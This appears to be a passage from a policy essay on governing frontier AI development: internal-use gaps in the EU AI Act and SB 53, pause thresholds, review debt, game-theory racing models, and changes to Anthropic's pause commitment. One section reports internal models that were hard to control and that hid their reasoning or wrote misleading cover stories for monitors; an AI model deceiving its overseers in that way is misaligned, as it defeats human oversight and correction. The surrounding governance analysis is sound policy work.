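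Pistillo shows that it is unsettled whether the AI Act covers purely internal use. The best argument that it does has two steps. First, the act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Second, under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once it is built into such a system. Most useful internal models are built into such systems, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much work.

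But the same recital exempts a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers its research assistant. The argument is weak for a model that writes much of the code behind a commercial chatbot, but stronger for one that only runs experiments. The act also excludes research and testing before a model goes into service, the exclusion at issue in the break-in cases. The Commission could reduce the doubt by publishing guidance on when the act applies to internal use.

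SB 53 mentions internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must review its assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could argue that daily use by 200 engineers is only a trial.

The state normally receives summaries of internal risk every three months, about as often as Anthropic releases a new model. The summaries don't have to include test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to verify them. New York's register of developers will show officials which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running.

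### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

Rules about release handle unsafe internal models badly. In late November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

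Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell products built with their help. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the companies would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The company had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. Six days after the article, Anthropic announced its pause on releasing new advanced models.

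The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these doubts. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied in its published reply that its internal models were hard to control, and an unreleased OpenAI model had already caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct and counts against the third proposal. A company that stopped releasing its best models would protect the public from their misuse, but it would also avoid most of the reports that SB 53 and the EU code require, just when its models had become hardest to control. Its staff could still use those models to build stronger ones.

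### Remedies built for speed

Legislators can let officials update a law's thresholds without a new vote. The AI Act lets the AI Office add individual smaller models, and it lets the Commission change the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. According to a California Legislature analysis, California's Department of Technology can only offer the legislature guidance, starting by January 2027. If lawmakers then acted as quickly as they did on SB 53, a new threshold would apply from January 2028, by which time Anthropic, at its recent pace, would have made four or five more releases.

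CSIS points out that a computing threshold can become wrong in either direction, since large models may prove harmless and small ones dangerous. Officials with the power to update a threshold would therefore need regular data on both internal and released models. The process would also need published criteria and a quick appeal for companies, because officials who can tighten a threshold without a vote can usually loosen it the same way.

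Another remedy is to set the conditions for stopping in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by more than a set amount. But share prices are public and an exchange halts trading for all its members at once, whereas an AI developer measures its own model, often with tests the public can't see, and stops only itself.

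OpenAI's Astra is the best recent test of such a stop. In mid-August, OpenAI slowed the model's release because it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Anthropic said the same week that its own most capable models required no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical threshold, but announced that it would still release the model broadly soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

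The threshold led OpenAI to slow down and restrict access. Restricting the dangerous abilities may have been the right response. But OpenAI applied the test, chose the safeguard and decided when it was good enough itself, within about three weeks, while rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. A stop will hold only if someone other than the developer confirms that the conditions for restarting have been met.

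Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a more gradual version for internal models. It borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Here, a riskier model would need stronger isolation, fewer tools or more frequent audits. One of Mehta's three measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

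damage score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and rates its autonomy at 0.8 and its reach at 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 8 × 10²⁴. If the company then connects the model to most of its internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold, to 4 × 10²⁵, and stricter controls apply. Under a threshold based on training compute alone, the controls would stay the same.

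Mehta would also tighten controls immediately if a model crossed a predeclared danger threshold, and would review the reporting rules every year, with an emergency process for new kinds of risk. The scheme is hard to apply because someone has to decide whether a model's autonomy is 0.5 or 0.8, and the company benefits from the lower score. Mehta's other two measures, how much testing a model has had and how consistently it behaves under pressure, depend on tests. Anthropic said its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured the gains in Model 2's abilities, and models that recognise a test may behave better in it. The scheme would need outside scorers with access to the company's systems, and Mehta acknowledges that no US agency has a mandate to collect such reports.

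Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could, as early as next week, start publishing two numbers for each new generation of models, along with a rule stating what must be complete before it takes the next major step. The first number, the time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, the time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were fixed beforehand.

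The term "review debt" describes a company starting on a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 10 weeks and one team needs 14 weeks to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model 14 weeks after it is ready, but the fifth model 30 weeks after it is ready. A second team would keep the delay at 14 weeks, but each review would still end four weeks after the next model was ready, too late to influence how the company built it. Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog, but reviews will finish before the next model is ready only if they get faster or the developer slows down.

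Those numbers are invented but not far from real ones. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks and covered a single question. Anthropic's last two releases came 12 and 10 weeks after their predecessors.

The two clocks wouldn't show that a model is safe, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Companies could also start the first clock late or ask for an easy review. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks, hold the raw logs and publish any decision to override the rule. Under their definition, the building time of a model like Model 2 would never end, because it is never ready for release. The company should therefore also record the day its staff first use a model for real work, and have some of the checking done by then.

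## What competition does to safety commitments

An AI developer that slows down so its safety checks can catch up may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that doesn't. The table shows a simple model of this problem from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Companies A and B each decide whether to develop AI cautiously or fast, and each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

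| | B is cautious | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies would rather be cautious together than fast together. But if B is cautious, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and only 1 by being cautious. Going fast is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Game theorists call any game with this order of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

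A law can change the result. If a company expects a 2-point penalty for going fast, its expected payoff from going fast drops from 4 to 2 against a cautious competitor and from 2 to 0 against a fast one. Caution now has the higher payoff in both cases, so both companies choose it and neither is penalized. But if the law applies only to A, B goes fast and gets 4 while A holds back and gets 1, which is less than the 2 A would get with no law.

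The result also changes if each company prefers caution whenever the other is cautious. Suppose racing ahead of a cautious competitor has a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a disaster would ruin the faster company too. Going fast is still the best reply to a fast competitor, so there are now two stable outcomes: both companies are cautious or both go fast. Which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should be cautious if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that B will be cautious, so A needs good evidence about B more than it needs a penalty.

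### What the formal models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between fast and cautious with a sliding scale. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each settles on this level, up to a maximum of 1:

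safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. The enmity, e, runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams and both e and µ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because both teams cut the same corners and neither becomes more likely to win. If there are five teams instead, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams but e is 0.5, it falls to zero.

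These teams choose once and the winner takes everything. Real developers release one model after another and can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium the economists find, and when it is high, only pacing survives. In between, either can happen. For two firms that start level with safety knowledge, pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if

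risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If safety advances at half of top speed and racing would raise profits by 20% a year, the risk has to be at least 10% a year. Two firms that put it at 3% would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely.

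In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers earn 59 points each if they always take care, and 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster if they never do. Both therefore do better by skipping safety until the risk of disaster passes about 13%.

How companies judge the risk therefore matters as much as how they judge their competitors. Both models also include only the developers' own potential losses. Society would lose far more, so companies could all be content with a pace that is much too fast for everyone else.

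### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic originally said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if development outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In October 2024 the company restated this commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

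Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the old promise into two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, and the second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic said it dropped the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

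Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. Holden Karnofsky made a different argument, that Anthropic was under pressure to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. This suggests that assessments should become more honest once they can no longer force a slowdown. But the pressure was so strong mainly because a slowdown would have applied to Anthropic alone, so his argument also depends on competition.

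In July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate a commitment that cut their returns. The sums involved have grown since then. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

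Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic did follow its own procedure for changing the policy. The critics' stronger argument is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was ever tested in that way.

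The promise may never have restrained competitors much, because in the first game B goes fast whether or not it believes that A will be cautious. But the public lost a clear test of when Anthropic ought to stop.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The AI Safety Index found that four companies had weakened their pause pledges. All four have published clauses that take other developers into account. The table compares these clauses. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, so its clause may change.

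| Policy | What other developers' conduct changes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that it can't yet match |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment |
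| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model crosses the most serious threshold only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |

OpenAI's and Google's clauses let them weaken their safeguards when a competitor is careless. OpenAI's is more demanding because the company has to tell the public when it uses the clause. Meta's applies automatically, because once a competitor has released a model that helps with a particular attack, a Meta model with the same ability no longer uniquely enables that attack. If every developer used Meta's rule, only the first to reach a dangerous ability would have to stop.

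Anthropic's clause works in the other direction, making the company more careful when others are careful. A company should behave this way in the second game, where caution is the best response to caution. But the clause sets a demanding condition by requiring "strong evidence" about all of Anthropic's competitors. If there were four, and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be 41%. One careless competitor close behind is enough to remove the duty to delay, and the old promise would have made the most difference in that case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

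Another clause applies if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

### Four executives on one day

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement eventually signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

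The heads of four AI companies publicly supported slowing AI progress on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for it at 10 a.m. Elon Musk of xAI wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, Amodei and Hassabis had both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

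The offers came with conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not as halting training. Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to the first of the plan's three steps, which is to give outside evaluators employee-like access. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Amodei says this would need government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until there is one, Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows.

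An executive gives up very little by saying that everyone should slow down, and a company in either game would gain if everyone did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Anthropic acted alone in November, on a small scale. It paused general releases of new advanced models, delayed a training run by six weeks, and adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, according to the terms quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

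In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much these measures would delay two milestones. The figures are medians, with wide uncertainty, from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
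|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, kept up throughout | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

Häggström compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. The comparison is harsh, since Anthropic calls its offer a small first step. Anthropic will accept a delay of 14 days on its own but wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. The difference gives a rough idea of how competition affects safety commitments.

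A company could go further and make its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading developer stop work on capabilities, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody follows. In the first game, A would lose 1 point in each round it paused alone and gain 1 in each later round in which both were cautious. Even a one-in-ten chance of being followed would make up for one round's pause if the joint caution lasted more than ten rounds. As Irving acknowledges, this would be hard because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were really following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

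### Governments under the same pressure

Governments have reason to regulate AI developers lightly, because companies may invest elsewhere and another country may pull ahead. In the United States, people trying to stop states from regulating AI have made both arguments. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override these laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

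Supporters of an override say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down. A single federal law has the advantage that it can cover every company in the country, but it helps only if it contains its own penalty. An override without one would remove the existing state penalties and put every American developer back in the first game.

Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier models but would let federal law override state law on more ordinary questions, such as deepfakes. The three main proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

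The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, partly because of competition. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months, and the EU later agreed to a delay. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The EU kept to its dates for the rules on general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones, with enforcement starting in August 2026.

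Rivalry with China is the most common argument against slowing down, and Anthropic uses a version of it. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes a future in which the United States fails to close loopholes in its chip controls, Chinese companies catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Amodei would let American companies slow down only by the length of their lead, so tighter controls would also give them more time for safety by extending that lead. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility makes a race more dangerous, and the Chinese government sees export controls as hostile. The controls could therefore add time but make an agreement harder to reach.

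Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if talks failed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of it, the American lead might be enough.

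In September, during a state visit by China's president, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but it could give each side some evidence of how the other behaves.

### Lobbying for and against binding rules

The companies have lobbied for and against AI regulation, including California's SB 1047 and SB 53. They and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

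A company can want binding rules out of self-interest without wanting to harm its competitors. In the first game, a penalty that applies to every company raises each one's payoff from 2 to 3. But a leading company can also gain from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself.

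One way to tell the two motives apart is to look at what a company asks for in return. Amodei says that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. This shows only that Anthropic isn't seeking the usual favours, since it would still benefit if rules kept competitors from catching up.

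### What an agreement would have to verify

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A framework that limited AI development would need a way to detect violations.

How fast it caught them would matter a great deal. Suppose A and B play the first game over and over, neither knows when it will end, and A stays cautious until it finds B going fast. B gains 1 point in each round it cheats unnoticed and loses 1 in each round after A finds out and speeds up too. B therefore gains overall if it can hide its cheating for more than about half of the remaining time. In early 2026, internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. With that gap, an agreement that let outsiders watch only public models would give companies a reason to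 cheat once they thought the race had less than four months left. Fudenberg and Koh similarly conclude that pacing is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their internal capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also do harm. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know either their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that sees a competitor close behind takes fewer safety precautions. The models give different results because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a team that cheats. This suggests that inspectors in a real agreement should tell each side whether the other is keeping to the limits, but reveal as little as possible about how capable the other's AI systems are.

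Some limits on AI development are harder to verify than others. Anyone can see whether a company has paused its releases. To verify a pause in training, inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are running. A waiting period is harder to verify, because inspectors would have to read a company's internal logs to see who used a new model and for what. Limits on research are harder still, since a few people with a good idea may need little computing power to test it.

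Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because neither country trusts the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent for inspections between rivals: in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Experiments are harder to count than missiles, but data centres are large and use a lot of power, so an agreement could begin with those.

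METR's team inside Anthropic could probably tell now whether the company keeps its promise of a 14-day waiting period. METR has no such access at DeepSeek.
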